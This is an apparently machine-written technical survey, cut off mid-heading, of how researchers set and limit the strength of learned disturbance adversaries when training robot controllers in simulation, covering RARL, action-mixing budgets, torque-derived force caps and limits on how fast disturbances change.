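# Setting and scheduling the strength of learned disturbance adversaries in reinforcement learning

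## Training a controller against a learned source of disturbance

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error. Many of these tasks are physical, such as balancing a pole on a cart, making a one-legged robot hop or steering a car. A disturbance adversary is a second learning program that pushes the robot, corrupts its commands or changes the physics under it, and earns reward when the first program, the controller, does badly. Researchers use adversaries because a controller that has coped with interference in a simulator may cope better with a real machine, which never behaves quite as the simulator predicts. The designer has to choose how hard the adversary may push, because the controller learns nothing from an adversary that is too weak, and one that is too strong can stop it from learning at all.

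The controller is a policy, a function that takes the current state, such as joint angles and velocities, and outputs an action, such as a motor torque. The function is usually a neural network. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and produces a reward, a number the designer defined in advance. The return is the sum of these rewards over an episode, often with later rewards counting slightly less. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return, which takes many episodes. Running them on a physical robot would be slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so most training happens in a physics simulator.

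A simulator runs on particular assumptions about friction, mass and so on. Together they make up the nominal model, and the return a controller earns under them, with no disturbance, is its nominal performance. Its worst-case return is the lowest expected return it gets across a whole set of altered models. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark of robust learning methods, write the classical aim of the field as

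$$\max_{\pi}\ \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi; P)$$

where $J(\pi; P)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the physics follow model $P$, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of models the controller should survive. In words: find the policy whose worst case is best. Adding models to the set can only lower the worst case, so a worst-case figure means little unless one knows which set it refers to.

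Domain randomization is the best-known way to prepare a controller for errors in the simulated physics, and it uses no adversary. The designer lists the uncertain quantities and gives each a range, and the simulator draws new values for every episode. This trains the controller to do well on average over the ranges, but it depends on the designer listing the right quantities.

### A game between two policies

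Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, argued that nobody can list everything that might differ between a simulator and the world. Their method, usually known by its initials RARL, trains a second policy to find the controller's weak points. (They call the controller the "protagonist", as many later papers do.)

The formal setting is a two-player zero-sum Markov game. At each time step both policies observe the same state $s_t$. The controller picks an action $a^1_t$, the adversary picks a disturbance $a^2_t$, and the simulator applies both before moving to the next state. The controller then receives the reward $r_t$ and the adversary receives $-r_t$. Whatever one gains the other loses, which is all that "zero-sum" means. The solution is an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither side can do better by changing its own:

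$$\max_{\mu} \min_{\nu} R(\mu, \nu) = \min_{\nu} \max_{\mu} R(\mu, \nu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the controller's policy, $\nu$ the adversary's, and $R$ the controller's expected return when the two meet.

Computing such an equilibrium exactly is infeasible for a robot with continuous joint torques, because the computation that standard methods require grows exponentially with the number of possible actions. RARL approximates it by training the controller and the adversary in turns. Both networks start from random weights. RARL freezes the adversary's weights while the controller plays episodes against it and trains for a set number of updates. It then freezes the controller's weights while the adversary trains for its own set number of updates, on the same kind of episode with the sign of the reward reversed. This cycle repeats for 100 rounds on the easiest task in the paper and 500 on the others.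 Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The scheme does not depend on TRPO, and more recent versions use other algorithms.

Random pushes are simpler than a trained adversary, but the space of possible disturbances can be larger than the controller's own action space, and random sampling rarely finds the disturbances that matter. If the adversary is fixed, the controller can learn to resist just that one pattern of pushes. An adversary that keeps learning continually searches for disturbances that make the current controller fail.

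Training the two sides in turn does not guarantee that they reach the equilibrium. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* that an equilibrium always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. With neural networks, however, the joint optimization is generally neither convex nor concave, and the two sides can keep adjusting to each other without converging. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) report in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* that earlier work showed RARL to be unstable on linear-quadratic problems, the simplest textbook case in control theory.

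### Forces in place of wrong physics

Pinto and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks and chose by hand where the adversary could push in each. In the inverted pendulum task, the controller slides a cart left and right to keep a pole upright, and the adversary applies a two-dimensional force to the centre of the pole. The hopper is a flat, one-legged robot with three motorized joints, and the adversary pushes on its foot. The walker has two legs and six joints, and the adversary applies a separate force to each foot. The adversary pushes on the torso and both feet of a running "half-cheetah", and on the centre of a three-link swimmer. The adversary can therefore do things the controller cannot, and the designer can aim it at places where the robot is likely to be vulnerable.

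The learned pushes made physical sense. When the cart was still and the pole was already leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, it pushed in the direction of travel, so the controller had to speed the cart up further or lose the pole. Pushing against the motion would have been less effective because the controller could have slowed the cart down. On the hopper, the adversary held the robot back in mid-air and pushed it upward during ground contact, reducing the weight on the foot and therefore its grip.

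The reason for using forces at all comes from robust control, an older branch of engineering in which modelling errors count as disturbances acting on the system. Friction is the easy case. A floor with more grip than the simulator assumes acts on the robot like an extra force at the contact points, directed against the motion. Mass works in a similar way. Suppose the simulator gives a body the mass $m$ when its true mass is $m + \Delta m$, and let $F$ be the sum of all forces on it apart from gravity $g$. The true motion obeys $(m + \Delta m)a = F + (m + \Delta m)g$, which rearranges to

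$$m a = F + m g + \Delta m\,(g - a)$$

Adding the force $\Delta m\,(g - a)$ to the simulated body therefore makes it move exactly like the real one, despite its wrong mass. An adversary that can apply this force can reproduce the effect of the mass error, even if no one specified that the mass was uncertain.

A force can substitute exactly for an error in mass only if it acts on the body whose mass is wrong. On the hopper and the walker, the adversary could apply forces only to the feet, while the paper's mass tests changed the torso. Forces on the feet can destabilize a robot in some of the ways a heavier torso would, but they cannot fully reproduce its effects, so success on those tests had to come from a more general robustness that carried over.

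### RARL's results and what became of them

For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers with RARL and 50 with TRPO alone, from different random starting points. The table gives the return, plus or minus one standard deviation, of the best controller from each method, tested without disturbance.

| Task | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| Half-cheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
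| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

Training against an adversary did not consistently reduce nominal performance. Compared with the baseline, the best RARL controllers scored higher on two tasks, about one per cent lower on two, and the same on the pendulum. Averaged over all 50 runs, RARL scored higher on the four harder tasks. Its controllers also kept more of their return when the testers changed the torso's mass or the ground's friction. They again performed better when the testers froze each trained controller and trained a new adversary against it, though this is less surprising because they had been trained against adversaries of the same kind.

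Later experiments have been less favorable. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) found that training against a single learned adversary did not consistently make controllers more robust, and that new adversaries could easily exploit the trained controllers. Their adversary added its output to the controller's actions instead of applying outside forces, but their explanation applies to both kinds of adversary. Suppose a robot is learning to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north. The robot learns to lean north. It still leans when the wind stops, and a wind from the south may knock it over. They also pointed out that a controller's return against its own training adversary is hard to interpret, because a high return may only mean that the adversary was weak.

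In *Taming the Adversary* (2026), Lee and Lee re-ran RARL with 20 random seeds on two pendulum tasks. After training, they removed the adversary, applied a steady sideways force, and scored controllers by cost, where lower is better. On the single pendulum, RARL made almost no difference. Its cost was 0.59 with no force and 28.48 under the strongest force, compared with 0.61 and 28.76 for training with no adversary. On the harder double pendulum, at the two strongest forces, RARL had the lowest cost of any method except the one the paper proposes. But under gentler forces, controllers trained with random pushes did better than RARL.

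Wu and colleagues repeated the test against a newly trained adversary. On a walker task that rewards running, RARL controllers scored about 258 under attack, while ordinarily trained controllers scored about 261 without an adversary. Either RARL had made its controllers nearly immune or the new adversary was weak, and it is hard to tell which without a score for the ordinary controllers under attack.

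RARL remains a standard baseline and is one of the 17 robust methods in Chen and colleagues' library. On their main benchmark, where 100 is a strong reference score, robust methods as a group beat ordinary ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes of conditions and by 5.1 points under the most severe.

### The force limit as a setting for risk

Pinto and colleagues did not present their adversary only as a source of pushes. They began from a quantity called conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes, for instance the mean return over the worst tenth of cases. With $\alpha$ for the fraction counted and $Q_\alpha$ for the return that marks its upper edge, it is

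$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\rho \mid \rho \le Q_\alpha(\rho)\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the return. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 counts every case and gives back the ordinary average. Smaller values make for a more cautious controller, one that will give up some average return to make its bad days less bad.

Training on the worst tenth directly would mean running many episodes under many versions of the physics and keeping only the poor ones. RARL instead uses an adversary to steer episodes toward bad outcomes. It has no $\alpha$; the force available to the adversary takes its place. With zero force, RARL is ordinary training, and as the force grows, the controller trains on worse outcomes. Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces bias the sampling heavily and make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the controller from achieving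 the task.

This is an analogy, and a limit on force can't be converted to a percentile, because the harm a push does depends on the robot, where the push lands and how good the controller has become. *ACReL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) calls the link "only an informal one" and describes a different game in which it becomes exact, building on a result proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015). Instead of applying a force, the adversary in this game changes the probabilities of events that could have happened anyway, and its budget $\eta$ limits the total factor by which it can multiply them over an episode. At the equilibrium, the controller is optimal for conditional value at risk with $\alpha = 1/\eta$. For example, an adversary with a budget of 25 can make any course of events at most 25 times likelier, so it does the most damage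 by putting all the probability on the worst 4% of them, since 25 times 4% is 100%.

*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the most damaging move in a zero-sum game is almost always a disturbance at full strength. The limit on the adversary's strength therefore largely determines the size of the disturbances the controller meets in training.

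RARL has no rule for choosing the adversary's maximum force. The 2017 paper gives no numerical force limits. In the simulation code that Pinto released for the work, the user enters the maximum force, and the example sets it to 6 for the pendulum without saying why. *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes tuning the limit by hand until the controller got enough adversarial practice and could still perform as well as before. Other researchers have since let an algorithm make part of the choice, or raised the limit as the controller improves.

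## What a budget limits, and how physics can set it

In Pinto's pendulum example the maximum force is 6, but the adversary's strength also depends on where the force acts, how many directions it can take at once, how often the adversary may use it and how quickly it may change. Together these limits make up the adversary's budget. Most budgets are caps, meaning the disturbance may never exceed a stated size. The alternative is to allow any force and penalize the adversary for using it.

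### The parts of a budget

Let $d_t$ be the disturbance that the adversary chooses at time step $t$. It might be a push on the robot's foot, a change to a motor command or a new value for friction, and this choice of what to disturb is the channel. A cap can then have two parts:

$$\|d_t\| \le \epsilon, \qquad \|d_t - d_{t-1}\| \le \bar{\epsilon}$$

The number $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance at each step, and $\bar{\epsilon}$, which many methods leave out, limits how much the disturbance can change from one step to the next.

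The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for turning a list of numbers into a single size, and the choice of norm affects how strong an adversary a given cap allows. In the half-cheetah task, the adversary applies three two-dimensional forces, so $d_t$ has six components. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi and colleagues clip each component separately, which caps the largest component. With a cap of 1, the adversary can set all six components to 1 at once, and the ordinary (Euclidean) length of that disturbance is $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4. Under a Euclidean cap of 1, it would have to divide its strength among the six. Adding another point of attack also makes the adversary stronger under the clipping rule, although the stated cap stays the same.

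A norm also treats the components of a disturbance as comparable, which they often aren't. In *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* (2017), Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues disturbed the state of simulated robots, which mixes joint angles with velocities. They changed each component in proportion to its estimated effect on the policy, whereas a standard attack from image recognition changes every component by the same amount. Equal changes are reasonable for pixels, but a change of 0.1 in an angle and one of 0.1 in a velocity are different physical events.

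The same paper limits how often disturbances occur. A disturbance occurs at each time step with probability $\phi$, and when $\phi$ is zero, one occurs only at the first step of the episode. Mandlekar and colleagues calculated their disturbances from the gradients of the controller's network, without a second policy, but a designer could use the same method to limit how often a learned adversary acts.

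### Limits on changes to the controller's commands

An adversary that acts through the robot's own motors needs no special points of attack. The simplest version adds something to each command. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, replace the controller's action $a_t$ with $a_t + \delta_t$ and require the largest component of $\delta_t$ to be at most $\epsilon$. (They also do without a learned adversary, and search for the most harmful $\delta_t$ using an estimate of future return.)

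Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, set the adversary's strength with a mixing weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which they used in two ways. In the blended version, the motors receive a weighted average of the controller's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar{a}$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar{a}$$

In the takeover version, the motors receive the adversary's action with probability $\alpha$ and the controller's action otherwise. Averaged over many steps, the two versions produce the same command, but they disturb the robot in very different ways. With $\alpha = 0.1$, blending interferes slightly at every step, while takeover gives the adversary full control on about one step in ten. Tessler and colleagues compare blending to the robot being heavier or lighter than expected, and takeover to a sudden shove.

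Blending also differs from adding a capped disturbance, because the adversary can shift the command further when the controller's command is closer to full power. Suppose that commands run from −1 to 1 and the mixing weight $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the controller commands 0, the adversary can move the result anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, as it could with an additive cap of 0.1. If the controller commands full power, 1, the adversary can pull the result down to 0.8, a shift of 0.2, which is twice what the additive cap would allow.

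The attraction of the mixing weight is that the designer doesn't need to list what might be wrong with the simulator. Tessler and colleagues proved that training with takeovers is equivalent to preparing for the worst model in the set

$$\mathcal{P}_\alpha = \{(1-\alpha)P + \alpha P^{\bar{\pi}}\}$$

where $P$ is the nominal model and $P^{\bar{\pi}}$ describes how the robot moves when a policy $\bar{\pi}$ is in charge. The reward changes in the same proportion. One number thus defines a whole uncertainty set, the set of altered dynamics from which the adversary may choose. But the set contains only changes that the robot's motors could produce. If a robot has no means of pushing itself sideways, no value of $\alpha$ will include a side wind. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the convenience comes with this kind of restriction.

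They picked $\alpha$ by experiment. On the hopper, they trained controllers with five values from 0.01 to 0.2, then tested them without the adversary and with the robot's mass changed. The takeover version did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15, but for the blended version they found no clear relation between $\alpha$ and performance. They used 0.1 for both versions on other robots, and in most cases both beat ordinary training. On the inverted pendulum, however, the takeover version did worse than ordinary training. One of their explanations was that an adversary of this strength can prevent the controller from balancing the pole at all. So even though $\alpha$ has no units, a value that works well for one robot can work badly for another.

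This method did badly in later tests against learned adversaries. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained controllers with a version of it, then trained new adversaries to attack them. On the hopper, the return fell from 3188 to 1235, while controllers that had trained against a learned action adversary kept 2872. Part of the gap may come from mismatched budgets, since the attackers could add at most 0.2 to each command, whereas Tessler's method prepares a controller for having its commands mixed with an adversary's.

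### Limits on changes to the physics

The adversary can also alter the simulated physics directly. The cap is then a range for each physical quantity. Mandlekar and colleagues let quantities such as mass and friction vary between 0.5 and 1.5 times their nominal values. In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) choose three physical parameters for each robot and rescale each range to run from 0 to 1. The adversary can pick any point in the resulting cube. Such ranges are easy to interpret, and an engineer can often get them from a data sheet or by weighing the parts. But someone must know which quantities to include, as with domain randomization.

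More theoretical work leaves out physical quantities and puts a limit on the transition model itself, the rule that gives the probability of each next state. The adversary may choose any model $P'$ within a radius $\rho$ of the nominal one:

$$\mathcal{P}_\rho = \{P' : D(P', P) \le \rho\}$$

Here $D$ is a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Zouitine and colleagues mention earlier methods that use two such measures, the Wasserstein distance and the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared divergence compares the two models' probabilities for each outcome, so an adversary limited by it can make bad outcomes more likely but can't add new ones. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so an adversary limited by it can shift the robot to a nearby state that it would never have reached otherwise.

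The difference is large in a deterministic simulator, where each action leads to exactly one next state. A chi-squared adversary can only change the probabilities of outcomes that are already possible, so it has no effect there, however large its radius. A Wasserstein adversary can still nudge the robot at every step, even with a small radius.

### Why the numbers don't compare

A force cap of 0.1, a mixing weight of 0.1 and a radius of 0.1 limit different quantities, so their values are not directly comparable. Matching a mixing weight to a given push would require knowing the robot's mass, shape, motor strength and current posture, and the match would hold only for that instant. The effect of a budget also depends on how often the controller issues commands. If it issues them twice as often, a takeover probability of 0.1 gives the adversary twice as many takeovers per second, each half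 as long, and a cap on the change per step allows changes twice as fast.

Even caps on force, which all use the same unit, are hard to compare across robots. Reddi and colleagues tested their method on standard simulated tasks and chose the maximum force for each task by hand.

| Task | Maximum force | Where the adversary pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.0005 | each of the two arms |
| Cartpole | 0.005 | the pole |
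| Pendulum | 0.005 | the pole |
| Ball in cup | 0.1 | the ball |
| Reacher | 0.1 | the arm |
| Cheetah | 1 | feet and torso |
| Hopper | 1 | foot and torso |
| Walker | 1 | feet |
| Quadruped, running | 10 | the torso |
| Quadruped, maze | 600 | the whole body |

The largest value is 1.2 million times the smallest. Size and weight explain some of this, but the quadruped appears twice, with a limit of 10 for running and 600 for crossing a maze. In the maze, the force is a wind from one side that spreads evenly over the whole body and blows only while the torso is inside a marked zone. In the running task, the adversary can push the torso at any moment and from any direction. Because the forces differ in these ways, the maze adversary is probably not 60 times as strong as the running adversary, even though its limit is 60 times as large.

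Reddi and colleagues give a practical reason for the small values. Some tasks are very sensitive to disturbance, and on the acrobot, a double pendulum that has to swing itself upright, larger forces made the controller fail completely. They looked for forces large enough to produce robust behavior but small enough for the controller to handle. This is a sensible way to get training to work, but it ties the limit to what a particular learning algorithm can handle, and a more robust algorithm would have justified a larger force on the same acrobot. The limit is not based on the disturbances an acrobot might meet outside the simulator.

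The lack of a common unit also complicates comparisons between methods. Two of the other methods in the same paper attack through the controller's own motors, so the points of attack in the table don't apply to them, and one of them has an "adversary influence" of 0.1 instead. There is no obvious way to give every method an equally strong adversary. Liang and colleagues used the values from earlier papers, which for changes to actions were 0.2 on three of their robots and 0.15 on the other two. This makes papers easier to compare, but the values, like Reddi's forces, aren't based on real disturbances.

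### A cap from the robot's motors

For some robots, physics can set at least an upper limit on the budget. If a force is greater than the motors can resist, no policy can hold the robot in position, so practice against it is largely wasted. *FALCON* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to train humanoid robots to walk and move their arms while unknown forces pulled on their hands.

Each joint $j$ in the arm has a motor with a maximum torque, $\tau_j^{\lim}$. Holding up the weight of the arm already takes some torque, $\tau_j^g$. A force on the hand adds more, equal to the force multiplied by its lever arm, which is the perpendicular distance from the joint's axis to the line of the force. Let $J_{ji}$ be the lever arm at joint $j$ for a force $f_i$ in direction $i$, where the directions are forward, sideways and up. (Robotics textbooks collect these numbers in a matrix called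 the Jacobian.) The motor can hold the joint as long as

$$-\tau_j^{\lim} \le \tau_j^g + J_{ji} f_i \le \tau_j^{\lim}$$

Solving for the force gives the spare torque divided by the lever arm. Every joint has to hold, so the limit for the whole arm is the smallest of these values:

$$f_i^{\max} = \min_j \frac{\tau_j^{\lim} - \tau_j^g}{|J_{ji}|}$$

Suppose the shoulder motor can produce 25 newton-metres, gravity uses up 5 of them, and the lever arm is 0.4 metres. The shoulder can then resist (25 − 5) / 0.4 = 50 newtons. The wrist motor can produce only 5 newton-metres, of which gravity uses up 1, but its lever arm is only 0.1 metres, so it can resist (5 − 1) / 0.1 = 40 newtons. The cap is 40 newtons because the wrist reaches its limit first. A force in the opposite direction works against gravity, so the shoulder can resist (25 + 5) / 0.4 = 75 newtons and the wrist (5 + 1) / 0.1 = 60 newtons,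 which makes the cap in that direction 60 newtons.

The formula is an estimate because it uses the size of each lever arm without its sign, which gives gravity's contribution the wrong sign at a joint where a positive force produces a negative torque. Forces in several directions can also add up to more than a motor can take, even if each would be acceptable alone. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by drawing three random shares that sum to 1 and limiting the force in each direction to its share of the maximum. The lever arms change with the robot's posture, so the cap does too.

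To test whether the bound helped, they trained a second controller with forces drawn from a fixed range, up to 100 newtons in each horizontal direction, with no check on torque. They then tested both controllers with forces inside the bound and measured the average difference between the robot's target and actual upper-body joint angles.

| Force during the test | Error after training with the bound | Error after training without it |
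|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Half | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Full | 0.36 | 0.61 |

The test forces stayed within the bound, which may favor the controller that had trained on such forces. But the controller trained without the bound was also much worse when no force was applied, so training against forces too large to resist seems to have damaged its basic skills. Zhang and colleagues report that it learned to prioritize walking over controlling its arms. The forces were supposed to grow to full size during training, but without the bound they stopped at 60% because they kept exceeding the torque limits.

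The bound also made hand-tuning less important. Zhang and colleagues kept a fixed outer range as well, and when they doubled its horizontal limits from 50 to 100 newtons, the error under full force changed only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.36. They used the same force settings for two makes of humanoid.

The forces in these experiments were random rather than chosen by a learned adversary, so the result supports a torque-based cap for learned adversaries only indirectly. The cap may matter more for a learned adversary, because random forces are often well below the limit, whereas an adversary in a zero-sum game tends to push as hard as it is allowed to. If the limit exceeds what the motors can resist, such an adversary could make nearly every step impossible.

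A torque bound reflects the forces a robot's motors can withstand, which may be much larger than the disturbances the robot will meet. The bound also covers only the arms, so a robot whose wrists can hold 40 newtons might still fall over at 30. Measurement could help with both problems. Zhang and colleagues used a handheld force gauge to find the peak forces in real tasks, which were up to 40 newtons for opening a door and up to 100 for pulling a cart. They also pulled on standing robots to find how much force each could take before it lost its balance. They didn't set the training cap from these readings, but a designer would need readings like these to base a cap on the robot's working conditions.

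### Plausible pushes in implausible sequences

A cap can keep the disturbance realistic at every step and still permit a sequence of disturbances that could never happen. Mandlekar and colleagues, for example, vary a robot's mass between half and one and a half times its nominal value, a believable range for a robot that might be carrying something. But their method draws a new value each time it disturbs the physics, so the robot's mass can triple from one moment to the next. Liang and colleagues give the example of a wind that blows hard to the southeast and, one time step later, just as hard to the northwest.

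This freedom comes from the theory, where most results on robust control of this kind assume rectangularity, which means that the adversary may choose the dynamics for each state and action independently of its choices elsewhere. The assumption makes the problem solvable because it lets a solver find the worst case one step at a time. It also produces over-conservatism, in which the controller earns less return under the conditions it meets because it guards against disturbances that don't occur. Zouitine and colleagues give the example of a pendulum whose mass and rod length are uncertain. Under rectangularity, the controller has to prepare for a rod that changes length at every step.

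Their remedy is to limit the speed of change. If $\psi_t$ is the list of physical parameters at step $t$, the adversary must obey

$$\|\psi_{t+1} - \psi_t\| \le L$$

In training, $L$ is 0.001 on a scale where each parameter runs from 0 to 1, so moving one parameter across its full range takes at least 1,000 steps. The adversary now picks a small change to the parameters rather than their values, so the best action depends on the current parameters as well as the state. The standard method of calculating the best policy still provably converges if the controller can see the parameters, but that guarantee doesn't hold in the more realistic case where it can't.

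Zouitine and colleagues added this limit to two methods, RARL and the newer M2TD3. In both, the adversary changes physical parameters. They trained controllers for five simulated robots, with ten random seeds each, and scored them on a scale where 0 is ordinary training and 1 is M2TD3 without the limit. None of the controllers in the table below received these parameters as input.

| Training method | New slow-changing adversary | Average over fixed physics | Worst case over fixed physics |
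|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | −0.08 | −0.30 | 0.33 |
| RARL with the limit | 1.46 | 1.53 | 0.92 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3 with the limit | 2.90 | 2.91 | 1.02 |
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 1.68 | 0.52 |

The first column of scores comes from training a new adversary against each finished controller, with the same value of $L$. That test favors controllers trained under the same limit. The other two columns are more informative. They come from tests on 1,000 combinations of physical parameters, which were held constant during each episode. In these tests, the limit nearly tripled M2TD3's average score and left its worst-case score about the same, as one would expect if the unrestricted adversary had been forcing the controller to prepare for impossible changes.

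The worst-case scores vary widely between robots, though. The limit raised M2TD3's score from 1 to 1.49 on the half-cheetah, but lowered it to −0.06 on the four-legged "ant", slightly below the score from ordinary training. The limit brought RARL roughly level with domain randomization, which uses no adversary, but RARL still did no better than domain randomization in two of the three tests.

Liang and colleagues applied a similar limit to an adversary that alters the controller's observations or actions. They kept the usual cap $\epsilon$ on the size of each disturbance and added a cap on how much it can change from one step to the next, normally a fifth of $\epsilon$. With that setting, the adversary needs ten steps to go from full strength in one direction to full strength in the other.

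The learned adversaries often did more damage with the extra restriction than without it. When they attacked the actions of controllers trained with WocaR-PPO, the return was lower under the restricted attack on four robots out of five. On the hopper, for example, it was 2673 under the restricted attack and 2943 under the unrestricted one. The unrestricted adversaries could have used any sequence the restriction allows, so they had evidently failed to find the most harmful ones. Liang and colleagues suggest that with fewer options at each step, the adversary finds a good attack more easily, and that a robot has more trouble keeping its balance against a steady push than against pushes that alternate between left and right.

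The limit should be neither too tight nor too loose. In attacks on the observations of WocaR-PPO controllers, a limit of 0.02 on the change per step was the most damaging. The controllers recovered some of their return under looser limits, and with a limit close to zero the adversary can do little. Training with restricted adversaries did not by itself make controllers much more robust. When Liang and colleagues trained controllers in alternation with a restricted action adversary, the results under restricted attack were about as good as those of WocaR-PPO, which uses no adversary in training. Their own method, GRAD, did better on all five robots, but it also keeps a growing collection of past controllers and adversaries, so the improvement can't all be credited to the limit.

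A steady push is so effective because its effect on speed accumulates. Suppose an adversary may push a 40-kilogram robot sideways with up to 20 newtons. Pushing at full force for a tenth of a second changes the robot's speed by 20 × 0.1 / 40 = 0.05 metres per second, which is hardly noticeable. Pushing for two seconds changes it by 1 metre per second if the robot does nothing to counter the push. If the adversary reverses direction at every step, the effects almost cancel. All three sequences stay within the cap on force, and a limit on how quickly the force can change rules out only the last, which does the least harm.

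Limiting how fast a disturbance changes answers only half of the objection, because it doesn't limit how long the disturbance lasts. A gust of wind doesn't usually last for a whole episode, but the limits used by Zouitine and Liang let an adversary build up to full strength and stay there. Takeovers have the opposite bias, because long pushes hardly ever occur in training. If the adversary takes control independently at each step with probability 0.1, the chance that it controls five given steps in a row is one in 100,000.

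Duration matters for the robot as well. When Zhang and colleagues moved their controllers from simulation to real humanoids, the motors, especially in the wrists, quickly overheated under sustained high torque. With its arms in their default position, the real robot struggled with loads of more than 2 kilograms per arm. In a simulator that enforced the torque limits but did not model heat, the same controller carried more than 3 kilograms per arm. Pulling a cart caused less trouble because it needed high torque only in short bursts. So a force can be within a motor's torque limit at every instant and still be more than the motor can sustain. A cap calculated from torque limits alone would let an adversary apply such a force indefinitely.

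To rule out such sequences, a budget would also need to limit how long a disturbance lasts or its total over some period. The budget for Godbout and colleagues' adversary does cover a whole episode, but it limits changes in probability, which don't translate directly into seconds of force. For forces, a designer could set the limits from a recording of real disturbances over time, which would show the peak, the fastest change and the longest stretch near the peak. The peak readings from Zhang's force gauge would supply only the first of these.

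## When a budget is too large

Many papers warn that an adversary can be too strong, which can mean three different problems. The adversary may make the task impossible for any policy. It may leave the task possible but favor a policy that is too cautious for the conditions the robot will meet. Or a good policy may exist, but training may fail to find it. Pinto and colleagues mention unstable learning and impossible tasks in consecutive sentences, and *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) lists lost feedback, controllers stuck in poor regions and unsolvable tasks in one paragraph.

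The remedy for too large a budget depends on the problem it causes. If the task is impossible, the designer has to weaken the adversary or build a stronger robot. If the controller is too cautious, more training won't help, and the designer has to bring the budget closer to real conditions. If training has failed, a different training method may succeed with the same budget.

### Tasks that no policy can do

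Consider a cart on a track, and let $x_t$ be its distance from the centre at step $t$, positive on one side and negative on the other. At each step the controller moves the cart by $u_t$ and the adversary moves it by $d_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + d_t, \qquad |u_t| \le 1, \qquad |d_t| \le W$$

The task is to keep the cart less than 10 from the centre, where it starts. The controller receives the cart's position, but not the next disturbance, before it chooses its command.

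If $W$ is at most 1, the controller can hold the cart forever. It sets $u_t = -x_t$, which cancels the current position, so the new position equals the latest disturbance. The disturbance never puts the cart more than $W$ from the centre, so the next command is also within the controller's limit.

Now let $W$ be 1.2, and let the adversary always push away from the centre. The first push takes the cart to at least 1.2, because the controller had nothing to correct when it chose its first command. (If the controller moves off centre anyway, an adversary that has learned to expect this pushes the same way, and the cart ends up further out.) From then on the controller can take back at most 1 per step while the adversary adds 1.2, so the cart moves outward by at least 0.2 per step:

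$$|x_t| \ge 1.2 + 0.2\,(t-1)$$

At step 45 the right-hand side is exactly 10. No controller can prevent this, however well it has trained.

An episode of 30 steps would end before the problem appeared. The best controller can keep the cart within 7 of the centre for that long, so every episode would count as a success. If the reward depends only on staying inside the limit, this controller earns the full return against every adversary, so the adversary gets no signal about which pushes work better. Training a new adversary against the finished controller would not reveal the problem either if those episodes also lasted 30 steps.

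Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, derive conditions of this kind for linear systems of any dimension. Their method starts with the size of the allowed region, adds the most that the controller can correct in $k$ steps and subtracts the most that the disturbances can do. For the cart, this gives

$$10 + (k-1) - 1.2k = 9 - 0.2k$$

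The controller gets $k-1$ corrections because its first command comes before any disturbance. The result reaches zero at $k = 45$ and is negative for larger $k$, so no starting position is safe.

The largest disturbance a controller can withstand also depends on how the system behaves without control. Suppose the cart's distance from the centre grows by 10% per step on its own, as a leaning pole leans further. The controller then has to cancel $1.1x_t$ instead of $x_t$, and the largest $W$ it can withstand indefinitely falls from 1 to 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If the distance instead shrinks by 10% per step, the controller can withstand a $W$ of 1.2 and keep the cart within 2 of the centre, because at that distance the natural shrinkage of 0.2 offsets the 0.2 by which the adversary's push can exceed the controller's. The task becomes impossible only when $W$ exceeds 2, and that limit would be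 higher on a longer track. Trodden and colleagues find more generally that the critical disturbance in unstable systems depends mostly on how fast deviations grow, while in stable systems the shape and size of the allowed region matter more.

These conditions can prove that a disturbance is too large, but a disturbance that passes the test may still be too large. They also apply only to linear systems, and a hopping robot is far from linear because its foot repeatedly strikes and leaves the ground. The torque cap that Zhang and colleagues used for their humanoids also rules out some disturbances that are too large, but it doesn't account for the cumulative effect of smaller forces.

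### Policies that are too cautious

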